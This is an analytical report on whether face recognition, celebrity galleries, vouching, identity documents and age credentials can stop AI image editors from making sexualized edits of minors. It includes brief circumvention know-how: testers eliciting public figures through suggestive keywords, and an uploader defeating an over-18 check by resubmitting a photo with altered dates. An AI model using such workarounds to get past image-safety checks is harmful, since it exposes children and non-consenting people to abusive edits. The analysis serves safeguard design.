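With good photographs of adults, few searches now miss the right person. The main collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Grother and colleagues show that one developer, Rank One Computing, cut the share of searches that missed the right person from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with a gallery of 1.6 million and a false alarm rate of 1%.

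IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition, reports that it ranked first in searches of a 12-million-person mugshot gallery in NIST's latest round of testing, and that it cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry.

Some of the most impressive figures, however, don't apply to an automatic tool. In NIST's March 2025 update, an algorithm from Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared poor webcam pictures with 1.6 million good mugshots. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* explains that this test had no threshold, so every search returned a candidate. That suits a detective, who can look at the candidates and reject them all. An automatic image editor has no one to review them, so without a threshold it would get a wrong name for every child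 who isn't in the database.

According to Grother, a search will succeed if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the photograph there isn't too old, and the picture hasn't been manipulated and is of reasonable quality. Exceptions include twins and covered faces. An image company can buy a leading algorithm, but it has little control over the other conditions. For example, its users may well upload pictures they have already filtered or edited.

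### Children and the years between photographs

Children's faces are harder to match, mainly because they change so fast. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) compared pictures from a first session with pictures from six later sessions over two years. The best of four face-recognition models accepted only 47.55% of genuine pairs (two pictures of the same child) in the second session, and the results got worse as the time between pictures grew. The false acceptance rate was 0.1%, which would mean about 10,000 false matches per search in a gallery of ten million.

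Those poor results matter little here, because any age estimator can identify a toddler as a minor, and teenagers are the important group.

Grother reports a test of a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 that ran 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. Among people who were young teens in their gallery photograph, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males ten years later. It was most accurate for people between 30 and 60, and some other developers' algorithms did much better than Clearview's. A 16-year-old boy whose only photograph on record shows him at six would probably be harder to find than these teenagers, because a face changes even more between those ages.

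Young children also produce more false matches. Apple warns that false matches with Face ID are more likely for children under 13, whose distinct facial features may not have fully developed. A company could raise the match threshold for children, but it would then miss even more of the few children in its gallery.

For a childhood photograph, the tool would compare the uploaded picture of a child with a gallery picture of the same person as an adult. Which of the two is in the gallery shouldn't affect their similarity much, so miss rates would probably be close to those in NIST's test. With a miss rate of 15.5%, a tool would identify about 85 of 100 women from pictures of them as young teens. Without the capture dates, it would then classify all 85 as adults, so a more accurate matching algorithm would make the tool's decisions about these pictures worse. The 15 women it missed would probably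 fare better, because the tool would judge their age by how old they looked in the picture.

### The cost to everyone else

A company can't know in advance whose apparent age is misleading, so the simplest design is to search the database for everyone. To correct the classifier's errors in the earlier illustration of 1,000 uploads, the company would have to search for all 1,000 people, plus any bystanders it couldn't rule out as the subject of the edit.

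The safeguard could look up fewer people by searching only when a face looks close to 18. This limit is sensible, but it would spare fewer people than one might expect because most of the women in the Grok images looked young.

The gallery is also valuable to thieves. *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a researcher had found an exposed database belonging to ClarityCheck, a people-lookup service. People can't replace their faces after a leak the way they can replace a password. A gallery with verified birthdays would be even more valuable to thieves, and police forces, advertisers and the product teams of the company that runs it could also find new uses for it.

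The tool could also reveal a stranger's identity to an uploader. Face search already does this well. In *'Too dangerous'*, Allyn (2023) describes running a picture of himself through the search engine PimEyes, which found photographs he didn't know were online. If an image editor displayed the matched record, a man who photographed a woman on a train could learn her name by asking the editor to change the photo's background.

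### What engineering can fix

A company can avoid that last problem by never showing the record. Several other designs further reduce the loss of privacy, but none eliminates it.

One option is to match the face on the uploader's own device. Phones that unlock by face already do this, using a template of the owner's face stored on the phone. This method would suit someone who edits only pictures of herself. To identify a stranger, though, the phone would need a copy of the face database. With templates of 512 numbers at four bytes each, a database of ten million people would take up about 20 gigabytes, and any user's copy could leak. The company would also have to trust an answer from a device that the uploader controls.

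Deleting the face template immediately is easier. The company computes the template, compares it against the database and discards it, so a later breach exposes no history of who appeared in which upload. But the company has still searched for the people in the image, including bystanders, and it has to keep the database of reference faces.

Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough to calculate how similar two templates are. The gallery's owner then doesn't learn whose face the image company asked about, and the image company doesn't receive the gallery. The server has to work through every record, because skipping some would reveal something about the face, so searching a large gallery takes a lot of computation. Encryption doesn't make the match more accurate, so a sister's face gets the same score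 as it would without encryption.

The gallery could also return only "over 18" or "not over 18", which would keep the name and birthday from the image company. For an old photograph, the useful answer is whether the person was over 18 on the capture date, but an uploader could abuse this check. The uploader can submit the same picture repeatedly, changing the date in the file each time, to find the date at which the tool starts to allow a swimsuit edit. Halving the range at each attempt could narrow 30 years of possible birthdays to a single day in about 14 uploads. The company could limit repeated uploads of the same face, but it would then have to store the face, which conflicts with immediate deletion.

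A company could combine most of these measures, but someone would still need to hold a large database of faces and birth dates. The measures also would not add children to that database or capture dates to the image files.

### Meta's searches

Meta uses face recognition for safety on a large scale, but for narrower purposes. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes three. The company checks whether a suspected scam advertisement shows a public figure, and it compares a video selfie with an account's photographs when someone has lost access to the account. In limited circumstances, it also compares faces from public images with uploaded content to find material that breaks its rules on violent events or child sexual exploitation.

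In the last case, Meta says it is trying to match perpetrators, and it doesn't describe using the match to identify a child or look up an age. In all three cases, Meta checks whether a picture shows a particular person, which requires a much smaller gallery than identifying an arbitrary stranger. For scams, it also checks whether the advertisement misuses the image before removing it.

Meta acknowledges that it may still process bystanders' faces "incidentally and temporarily", and it deletes their templates after the comparison. It keeps templates longer for the people the scam check protects. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, the company makes these templates from their profile photographs, with consent where the law requires it, and uses them only for scam detection. After 12 months, it replaces each template with a new one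 made from the same photograph, and it continues to do so until the person opts out or deletes the picture.

An image editor could adopt parts of this design, such as the limited purpose and the option to leave. Keeping the gallery small would be harder, because the people in uploaded photographs could be anyone.

### PimEyes and the order of the checks

PimEyes is closer to what an image editor would need, since it searches for anyone. In October 2023 its chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the New York Times that the company had begun blocking searches for minors' faces. PimEyes then had a database of nearly three billion faces and handled about 118,000 searches a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). It had already banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children. Some parents, however, had used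 the service to find pictures of their children that they hadn't known about.

PimEyes used AI to judge from the uploaded photograph whether the person was a minor. It admitted that the method had trouble with teenagers, and the newspaper found in its tests that the camera angle also affected the result. Human rights organizations working on children's issues could still search for minors.

PimEyes is still running. Its *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* advertises a search of more than 10 billion images, with an accuracy of 99.5% in one place and 98% in another. In October 2026, Köver reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that a single photograph is enough to search for someone, and that users in Germany can pay €32.90 a month to look up as many as 75 faces a day. It is less clear whether the 2023 block on searches for children's faces is still in force.

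In the 2023 design, PimEyes estimated a person's age to decide whether to run the face search. An image editor that learned ages by matching would instead run the search to decide whether the person is a minor. To also keep children out of face searches, as PimEyes aimed to do, it would need an age estimate first. That estimate would block the search for the 24-year-old woman who looks 16, so the editor would never find her date of birth. It would allow the search for the 16-year-old boy who looks 22, but he probably isn't in the gallery.

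## Recognising public figures only

A famous 16-year-old boy who looks 22 is easier to protect than an unknown one, because his face and date of birth are probably on the web. A company could therefore build a narrower safeguard that keeps a gallery of public figures, uses the recorded date of birth for anyone it recognizes, and estimates everyone else's age from their appearance.

Encyclopedias and film databases publish the birthdays of most well-known people, so the company wouldn't have to ask anyone for a passport. The gallery could also be small, since 10,000 names would probably cover most of the actors, singers, athletes and politicians whose photos users want to edit. Anyone who stole the gallery would learn little that isn't already public.

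Famous people also seem to appear in far more than their share of edits. They were in 6% of the Grok images that Bouchaud analyzed, which included harmless ones. Since 10,000 people are only about one in 800,000 of the world's population, even a few percent is disproportionately high.

A date of birth would be useful for some public figures. Actors in their twenties often play high school students, and an age estimator may well classify them as minors. Some singers and athletes become famous long before they turn 18, and a few look older than they are.

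### Three ways to recognize someone famous

The simplest way to identify a public figure is to read the name in the instruction. If an uploader names an actress, the tool can look up her birthday without analyzing her face. But someone who uploads a photograph doesn't need to name her, because "put her on a beach" works just as well. Uploaders can also hint at a name. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that testers got the image generator to produce known public figures by using suggestive keywords instead of names. And if an uploader falsely labels a picture of a schoolgirl with the name of a 30-year-old actress, the tool will look up the wrong person. A name is therefore a good reason to refuse a request but poor evidence of age.

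A company can instead use a dedicated celebrity gallery. Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* describes a service that Google used to sell. It compared a face with a gallery of thousands of celebrities and returned a name, the position of the face, and an identifier for the person's entry in the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. A program could then look for a date of birth in that entry. Matching against a gallery will miss anyone who became famous after its last update, and it can confuse a look-alike with a celebrity.

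Some celebrity classifiers return only "celebrity" or "not a celebrity". That label is enough for a tool that refuses every edit of a famous person, but it doesn't give the person's age.

The third way uses a multimodal model, which handles both text and images. Its training data includes many captioned pictures of famous people, so it can often name them without a gallery. OpenAI used GPT-4 in this way to label faces when it tested DALL·E 3, and people then reviewed the labels. A model might also have learned a person's birthday in training, or it might search for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that can use live web search, although OpenAI doesn't describe using it to check anyone's age.

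Relying on the model's own ability to recognize public figures needs the least engineering but is the hardest to control. The company has no list of the faces the model can recognize and no match threshold to adjust. The model could identify a singer correctly but give the wrong birth year, or confidently mistake a stranger for a celebrity. Removing one person who objects is also hard, because the model doesn't store that person's face in a separate record.

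### False matches in a gallery of 10,000

A small gallery produces fewer false matches than a large one, but the number still matters. With 10,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million, the earlier formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

So the tool would wrongly match about 1% of uploads showing unlisted people to someone famous. If it handled 500,000 such uploads a day, that would be about 5,000 false matches. If 5% of those uploads showed minors, the tool would assign a celebrity's date of birth to roughly 250 children a day, and most of the celebrities would be adults.

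The share of matches that are wrong depends on how many uploads show public figures. Suppose 6% of uploads do, as in the Grok images, and the gallery contains all of these people and the program never misses one. In 1,000 uploads, it would find 60 public figures and wrongly match about nine other people, so roughly one match in seven would be wrong. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found public figures in fewer than 2.6% of images. At that rate, more than one match in four would be wrong.

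A company could cut the 5,000 daily errors to about 50 by raising the threshold until the false match rate is one in 100 million. The tool would then miss more celebrities, but the company could compensate by storing several good photographs of each. Relatives and look-alikes would still cause false matches at any practical threshold.

Alternatively, the gallery could include only famous minors. With 500 of them and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, the chance of a false match is 0.05%, and an error would usually block an edit of an adult's photo instead of removing a child's protection. This design would still protect the famous boy who looks 22. However, the company would have to keep face templates of well-known children, which some of their parents would presumably refuse to allow.

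### OpenAI's rules since 2023

OpenAI first tried to keep public figures out of generated images altogether. In the DALL·E 3 system released in October 2023, ChatGPT could refuse a request or remove the name, changing "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". A blocklist also covered specific people. An early version still sometimes generated public figures whom nobody had named, so OpenAI added a classifier that checked finished images for public figures.

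In tests with 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero at launch. Zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce a public figure. About 0.7% did, or three or four images. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these prompts, the image component refused another 29.0%, and the rest led to images without public figures.

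DALL·E 3 didn't need anyone's age for this rule, since it treated a famous adult and a famous child alike.

OpenAI changed this policy in March 2025 with 4o image generation. It allowed images of adult public figures, let them opt out, and sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. It argued that the new policy enabled educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

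Judging by appearance can't fully implement the rule on famous minors. At the time, ChatGPT could generate a photorealistic child from a text description, so it had to distinguish an invented 14-year-old from a famous one. This required identifying the famous child and, if they were close to 18, checking their date of birth. OpenAI didn't explain how it did either, though a name in the prompt would have been enough in many cases.

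OpenAI's rule is also unclear about whether the person's current age or their age in the picture counts. If a user asks for a 30-year-old actor as he looked in a film he made at 12, the public figure is an adult but the picture shows a real child.

Identity mattered less for uploads, because OpenAI refused to edit any image in which its classifier detected a photorealistic child, famous or not. The rule on famous minors is therefore better evidence about generating people from text than about matching uploaded faces.

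Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explained the policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang wanted the rules to apply equally regardless of status, and did not want OpenAI to decide who is "important enough". The company therefore created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. Jang also argued that people tend to overlook what is lost when a company blocks harmless uses, such as jokes and memes. However, OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision affected people under 18.

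An opt-out avoids some arguments about who is famous when a model works from text, because the model can depict only people it has learned about, but with an uploaded photograph it can depict anyone. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, which is the harder question for an image editor. By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* prohibited users from editing pictures of any real person without explicit consent, but it offered its opt-out form only to public figures.

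In October 2025, users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, made "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI and King's estate announced stronger guardrails for historical figures. Biometric Update reports that such videos also showed other people, including Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Tupac Shakur, and that OpenAI also strengthened its protections for living people who had not opted in. These historical figures all died as adults, so finding out their ages would not have protected them.

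According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), by March 2026 Sora blocked depictions of public figures, except those who used "characters", a feature that let people control who could use their likeness. OpenAI separately applied stricter rules to uploaded pictures of children and "young-looking persons". The latter category depended on appearance, so it included a 24-year-old woman who looks 16. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026.

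The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe no separate rule or opt-out for public figures. In the newer card, OpenAI groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures and attempts to get around the safeguards. In this mixed category, 1.64% of test prompts led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen. This rate doesn't show how well the system recognizes famous people, let alone famous minors.

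### Google's celebrity and child filters

Google's image tools check for celebrities and children separately. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation lists a "Child" filter, a "Celebrity" filter and a joint category called "Celebrity or child". The company can apply all three to both requests and finished images. A developer who receives the code for the joint category can't tell from it whether the filter detected a celebrity or a child.

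Developers can change some of this. Google has separate settings for people in general and for "prominent people", and a ban on all people overrides the prominent-people setting. Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known* lets developers allow or block prominent people, with allowing as the default. The rules are tighter for Veo, Google's video model. Google Cloud says Veo's filters reject photorealistic depictions of prominent people unless the project is on an allowlist. For children, the developer also has to choose the "allow_all" setting.

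Neither filter list mentions looking up a celebrity's date of birth. A famous 16-year-old boy who looks 22 could therefore get past both Gemini filters if the developer allows prominent people and the child filter relies on appearance. Looking up his date of birth would prevent this, but Google would first need a filter that returns a name.

Users report problems from both correct and incorrect matches. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer says Google's system rejected an artist's reference photographs even though the developer had a signed license from the artist. The filter may well have recognized the artist correctly, but a photograph doesn't show whether its subject has agreed to an edit.

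In *Critical Bug*, another thread on Google's developer forum, users of the video tool Flow complain that it blocks fictional characters and the users' own avatars as prominent people. These complaints don't establish an error rate, and the text filter may have caused some of the blocks. Some of the fictional faces may resemble real celebrities, since image models sometimes produce famous faces unprompted.

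### Limits on celebrity recognition services

An image company can't buy this kind of matching from Google, because Google Cloud shut down its celebrity recognition service on September 16, 2025. Before then, Google restricted the service to media companies and approved partners, for professional photographs in which celebrities were known to appear, so a user's snapshot of a stranger would not have qualified.

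According to Microsoft's *Customize a Person model in Azure AI Video Indexer*, its gallery is much bigger, with about one million faces based on sources such as IMDb, Wikipedia and top LinkedIn influencers. An automatic tool searching a gallery of that size would need a much stricter threshold than one searching 10,000 faces.

Microsoft offers its image recognition service only to customers who work directly with one of its account teams, and only for uses they select when they register. It can refuse an application at its discretion. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* explains that Microsoft introduced registration in June 2022. Microsoft announced at the same time that it would retire a feature that predicted age from faces, so it was limiting access to both techniques that this design combines.

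### Who counts as public

The gallery needs a rule for whom to include, and the companies' rules differ a great deal. Google's gallery included actors and athletes who make their living mainly by choosing to appear on television or in films, according to Google Cloud. Customers couldn't add names, even for private use. The consultancy BSR, which assessed the service's effects on human rights, had recommended including only people who had "actively and deliberately sought a role in public life".

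A teenager who goes viral in someone else's video and a politician's child haven't sought a public role. Google's definition would leave them both out, while a gallery based on Wikipedia might include them if they have their own pages. St. Clair, a writer and political strategist, might also be in the Wikipedia gallery but not in one based on Google's definition. OpenAI's promise after the King videos had the same difficulty, as Fortune (2025) found it unclear how the company would decide who counts as a public or historical figure.

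A company can leave doubtful cases, such as a politician's child, out of the gallery. The tool would then judge the child's age by appearance, as it would without a gallery. That works for a daughter of 12 but fails for one of 16 who looks 22, and her family makes her a more likely target than most teenagers. Including her would fix this, but it would put her in a face database because of her parent's job.

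Private people, such as the plaintiffs in Wisconsin and Tennessee, benefit less from the safeguard. Supporters can answer that protecting some people is better than protecting none, and that the appearance-based check still covers everyone else. This holds only if a match can add protection but never remove it. Otherwise, a false match could cause a child who isn't on the list to lose protection. The search also still covers everyone in an upload, famous or not.

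### Child actors and old photographs

Looking up an age works particularly badly for child actors, because hundreds of pictures of them as children may still be online when they are 30. A correct match to one of those pictures would return the actor's current age instead of their age in the picture, as with the picture of St. Clair at 14. A gallery with photographs from their whole career would make such matches more likely.

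Photographs of public figures have often been published, so a tool could match the picture itself, instead of the face, with a dated copy in a film or news archive. The earliest publication date sets an upper limit on the person's age in the photograph. If a magazine printed a picture of an actress when she was 15, she was 15 or younger when the photographer took it.

The date a picture first appeared online can prove that someone was a minor but not that they were an adult, because a picture that first appeared last week could be 20 years old. The method also misses unpublished family photographs and may miss heavily cropped copies. Still, it would correct many of the errors that face matching makes with child actors. A caption may also provide the person's name without face recognition.

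### Opt-out lists

An opt-out lets famous people decide what they will tolerate, rather than leaving the decision to the company. When the request is text, a list of names can catch many requests about people who have opted out. When the user uploads a photograph without a name, the tool has to recognize the person's face. People who want their faces used less therefore have to give the company a copy to store as a face template or something equivalent.

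Google's celebrity service could omit from its gallery any celebrity who opted out of recognition. If someone opts out of being edited, however, the safeguard needs them in its gallery so that it can recognise them and refuse the edit.

A company can reply that the list is voluntary and that famous people's faces are public anyway. OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit customers from using its services for face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. People who join an opt-out list could give that consent, but the other people whose faces the tool compares with the list have not given it.

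The reply is also weaker for private people, whose faces and names may not be public. If a company opened the list to them and a million joined, it would need a much stricter match threshold to avoid blocking edits for people who had never opted out. It would then miss more of the people who had asked for protection.

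## Asking the uploader or the depicted person to vouch

A company that asks for a statement about age or consent doesn't have to search for anyone's face, and many uploaders can give an honest answer. A mother who edits a picture of her son's birthday party knows who he is, how old he is and roughly when she took the picture. The date is especially useful because a face database can't supply it. An honest uploader could therefore settle the question of age in a childhood photograph, where face matching does worst.

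A statement also makes the person who gives it responsible for its truth. If a man claims that a woman agreed to an edit and she didn't, the company has grounds to close his account, and she may be able to sue him.

A weakness of vouching is that the people who want forbidden edits have the most reason to lie. A company can respond by asking for more, and the table lists these requests from weakest to strongest.

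| Request | What it establishes | Data collected | How a dishonest uploader defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause in the terms of use | The uploader accepted the terms | Nothing new | Ignores the clause |
| Tick-box for each upload | The uploader made a claim about this picture | A record of the claim | Ticks the box |
| Verified uploader | Who made the claim | The uploader's ID or payment details | Lies anyway, or borrows an account |
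| Parent's declaration | An adult claims to be the child's parent | The parent's name and the child's picture | Claims someone else's child |
| Document for the depicted person | A person with this name and face has this date of birth | The depicted person's ID and a face template | Borrows, steals or forges a document |
| Live enrolment | A person in front of the camera took part | The depicted person's face and often voice | Pressures the person or fakes the recording |

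The order reflects how hard it is to cheat on each request, not how much the request reveals about age. For example, a live recording can show that a woman agreed to an edit without showing that she is 24.

### Terms and tick-boxes

For still images, OpenAI relies on its terms. Its usage policies effective November 20, 2026 prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This is narrower than its July 2025 guidance, which required explicit consent for any edit of a real person. A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini could be mistaken for a real photo, but a cartoon of the same colleague probably couldn't. It is unclear whether the 2025 guidance still applies. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes checks on the instruction, the upload and the result, but no step where the tool asks about consent.

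YouTube has a feature that animates a person from a single photograph. The instructions in YouTube's *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features* include the reminder "Only use photos of others with their permission."

At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI restricted uploads showing a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). By March 23, 2026, OpenAI let users upload pictures of family and friends if they attested that they had the consent of everyone shown and the rights to the picture. As OpenAI described it, the attestation didn't cover age, so it didn't exempt young-looking adults from Sora's stricter rules.

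OpenAI announced the end of Sora the next day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The app closed in April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the developer API. That left little time to find out whether the attestation worked.

A tick is evidence of consent only if dishonest uploaders are less likely to give it than honest ones. In terms of odds,

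odds of no consent after the tick = odds before × P(tick | no consent) / P(tick | consent).

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 uploads lack consent, every honest uploader ticks the box, and so do 45 of the other 50. Then 45 of the 995 uploads that go ahead lack consent, or 4.5% instead of 5%. If the box deterred 40 of the 50, the share would fall to about 1%. The share depends almost entirely on how many people the box deters.

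The Sora 2 card has no such figure. In OpenAI's tests, the safeguards caught 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, but this rate measures how well they detect sexual content, whether or not the person agreed.

A tick-box may still do some good by reminding an honest user to ask a friend first.

### Uploaders with a verified identity

A threat to ban someone is weak if they can open another account. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Utah brought a case against Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub. According to the FTC (2025), Aylo promised to ban people who uploaded child sexual abuse material, but from October 2022 it only stopped them from reusing their username or email address. Many banned users allegedly opened new accounts and continued uploading. Checking each uploader's identity would make that harder. X may have made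 it slightly harder by limiting Grok's image feature to paying users, since a payment card can usually be traced to a name.

A verified name doesn't make the claim true, and the uploader may be honestly mistaken. Someone who met the 16-year-old boy at a party could take him for 22, just as an age estimator would.

The threat also works only if someone notices the edit. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so the people in them had some chance of finding out, but many other image editors return the picture privately to the uploader.

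Google has a complaint form for people who do find out. The complainant uploads the picture and completes a selfie check with a liveness test, which is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Google uses the check to verify that the complainant is the person in the AI-generated picture, and may restrict the account of the user who made the picture. The check compares only the complainant's face, so it needs no gallery of strangers. But complainants must be at least 18, so the 16-year-old boy can't use the form. Removing the picture requires a separate request.

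### Parents and their children's pictures

A parent who vouches for the depicted person concedes that the person is a minor. The remaining question is whether this adult may decide for the child, and a parent usually may if the edit is harmless.

OpenAI's 2025 ban did not let parents vouch for their children. It stopped a father from editing his daughter's picture just as it stopped a stranger. Google's rules depend on the product. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, but has no specific rule for parents.

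In *Content policy clarification*, a post on Google's developer forum, Julie asked about a planned French shop that would turn parents' photos of their children into superhero posters. All 24 test edits of Julie's own children had succeeded. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that the plan generally complied with the policy if customers held the intellectual property rights to their photos.

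That condition does little to protect a child. Copyright usually belongs to the photographer, so a stranger who photographs a girl in a park would meet it, while her mother might not meet it for a school portrait.

Google's video model, Veo, is stricter. Erkut_Melek, in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, described a Turkish service that turns a child's photo into a storybook character with the parents' explicit approval, but Veo blocked even the cartoon. Michael_Epstein, in *Safety protocols prevent the use of children*, complained of being unable to make videos with pictures of grandchildren. But Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists Imagen 4 among the image models that allow minors by default.

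A company could ask for proof of parenthood, but a birth certificate has no photograph. It only connects a child's name to the parents' names, so the company would also need a passport to connect the name to the face. It would then hold two sensitive documents just to approve a harmless edit, such as a superhero poster. Some parents also abuse their children, so even good proof of parenthood would not justify allowing a sexualized edit.

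### Documents for everyone shown

A 1988 US record-keeping statute, 18 U.S.C. 2257, requires producers of sexually explicit material to examine an identity document for every performer and keep a record of the performer's name and date of birth. Card networks later added their own conditions. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to ensure that the sites document the age, identity and consent of everyone shown.

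These rules work best for a producer who hires the performers and can ask for a passport before filming. Pornhub had less direct contact with the people in its videos, because until December 2020 anyone could upload to it. The FTC alleged that for some of its content, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, lacked the records that federal law requires, even though it had promised to keep them.

Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025) report in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Aylo eventually removed more than 10.5 million videos after Visa and Mastercard threatened to stop doing business with it. The company then accepted uploads only from its commercial partners and from individuals who had submitted identity documents. Even so, the complaint alleges that Aylo later found thousands of abusive or non-consensual videos whose titles made their nature clear and that had been on its sites for more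 than a year.

This is useful evidence on whether such checks reduce violations, but it doesn't show by how much. The removal must have included many abusive videos and an unknown number of lawful ones. Measuring the effect of the document check would require the share of abusive videos among new uploads before and after it began. The closest figure comes from a backlog of videos that users had flagged. Aylo reviewed 70,000 of these and found that 30% were child sexual abuse material, but flagged videos are far from a random sample.

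The videos that remained also don't prove that document checks fail. Some may have come from commercial partners, and Aylo may not have applied its own rules. Aylo told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the material in the case predated 2020. It also said that it had since added identification and proof of consent for performers, and that the settlement made no substantive change to its practices.

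The settlement is more precise about age than most rules for image editors. For older videos, Aylo must verify that everyone shown was at least 18 when the content was created (age at capture). But if the creation date is unavailable, it may use the person's age on the upload date. An image editor that copied this fallback would wrongly treat St. Clair's childhood picture as one of an adult, just as it would if it relied on a face match.

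An image editor would also have far more checks to do. If it handled 500,000 uploads a day and reviewers spent two minutes on each document, it would need about 2,000 of them working eight-hour shifts. Software could do most of the checks, with some loss of accuracy.

### Whose documents, and whose face

Aylo's performers at least sent in their own documents. The FTC alleged that Aylo told them a vendor would collect and secure their data, then obtained the data from the vendor and kept it indefinitely, without encryption or a firewall. Ferguson and colleagues add that Aylo emailed unencrypted copies of passports, driving licences and birth certificates to many employees who weren't supposed to have them.

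With an image editor, the uploader would hand over someone else's documents. The depicted person would bear the risk of a leak, perhaps without knowing that the company had a copy. The rule would also give a man who wants to edit pictures of his ex-girlfriend a reason to keep a copy of her passport.

A document can't establish the age of the person in a photograph unless it is matched to that person. Matching them requires one-to-one verification, which doesn't need a large gallery of faces but still processes the depicted person's face. Illinois law may require that person's written release.

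A random stranger's licence would almost never pass a single comparison, but an uploader can choose which licence to submit. To get a 16-year-old girl past the check, he could try her older sister's licence, although a strict threshold might reject it. He could also use another image editor to paste the girl's face onto an adult's licence, and the two faces would then match because both are hers.

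Modern passports have a chip with a portrait and date of birth signed by the government, and a phone can read it. A pasted face would fail this check. The uploader also needs the physical passport, which is an advantage because most strangers couldn't get it. Relatives and partners often could, though, and having someone's passport doesn't show that she agreed to the edit.

### Live enrolment

Consent is easier to establish if the depicted person enrolls themselves. Sora 2's characters feature, at first called cameos, worked this way. A user made a short video and audio recording, which OpenAI used to verify the user's identity and capture their likeness. The user could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video featuring them, including other people's drafts.

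Google's avatars are similar but more limited. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* tells account owners to record themselves and follow prompts such as turning their head. Google may use the recording to check that a real person is giving permission, and it warns that some jurisdictions may treat the data as biometric. According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, the feature is available only to adults and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In July 2026 users could make Gemini videos only with their own avatars, but Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better* (2026) found hints that Google might let friends share avatars.

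These designs avoid much of the matching problem by using the recording instead of an uploaded photograph. The tool makes the new video from a face it already has, so it doesn't need to work out whose face it is. The company also knows the date of the recording, so it needs only a date of birth to work out how old the person was at the time.

The date of birth is still a weak point. The 16-year-old boy who looks 22 could enrol if he had entered a false birth year when he opened his account. YouTube requires a government ID as well as a selfie video from creators who enrol in its likeness detection, a feature that finds videos using a creator's face.

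OpenAI also used classifiers to check Sora 2 cameos for possible minors and applied tighter limits if it found one, rather than treating enrolment as proof of adulthood. A young-looking adult could therefore face those limits even after recording herself.

Enrolment works for selfies and photos of friends because the people in them can take part. If someone photographs a woman on a train, she can't turn her head for the enrolment check and doesn't know that anyone wants her to. The tool can then only refuse the edit. OpenAI intended Sora 2 to do this at launch by blocking videos of real people who hadn't consented through a cameo. Refusing protects the woman without finding out her name or age, but it also blocks harmless edits of anyone who hasn't enrolled, such as a user's dead grandfather.

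The more people a photograph shows, the less likely it is that all of them have enrolled. If each person enrols independently with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* people in a picture have enrolled is *q*^*n*. With *q* at 30%, that is 9% for two people and under 1% for four. Friends probably tend to join the same services, so the real chance would be higher for them.

An adult can't make a live recording of themselves at 14, so enrolment also can't cover their childhood photographs. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the documentary company Tanukifilms explained that it wanted to animate childhood pictures of women who are now mothers and grandmothers, so that their younger selves could sit in an interview chair and nod. The women had supplied the pictures and signed releases, but Veo's child filter blocked the work. A signed release seems a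 good enough reason to allow an animated nod, provided that Google can trust the release.

### Credentials that reveal only "over 18"

An age credential could replace the passport. A government office or bank checks a person's date of birth and signs a digital statement that the person is over 18, which is stored on the person's phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone presents the statement and proves that the statement belongs to that phone. The website doesn't learn the person's name or birthday. In the most private designs, the proof looks different each time, so websites can't use it to link a person's visits.

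This is close to ideal for the 24-year-old woman who looks 16 and wants to edit a picture of herself. She takes a selfie in the tool and presents her credential, and the tool stops treating her as a minor. However, a minor could borrow an adult's phone.

It helps much less when the user isn't the subject. A man of 30 who uploads a picture of a 16-year-old girl can present his own valid credential, which proves only that he is an adult. For the credential to say something about the girl, the request has to reach her:

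1. The uploader enters the depicted person's phone number or email address.
2. The tool sends that person a link with the picture and the instruction.
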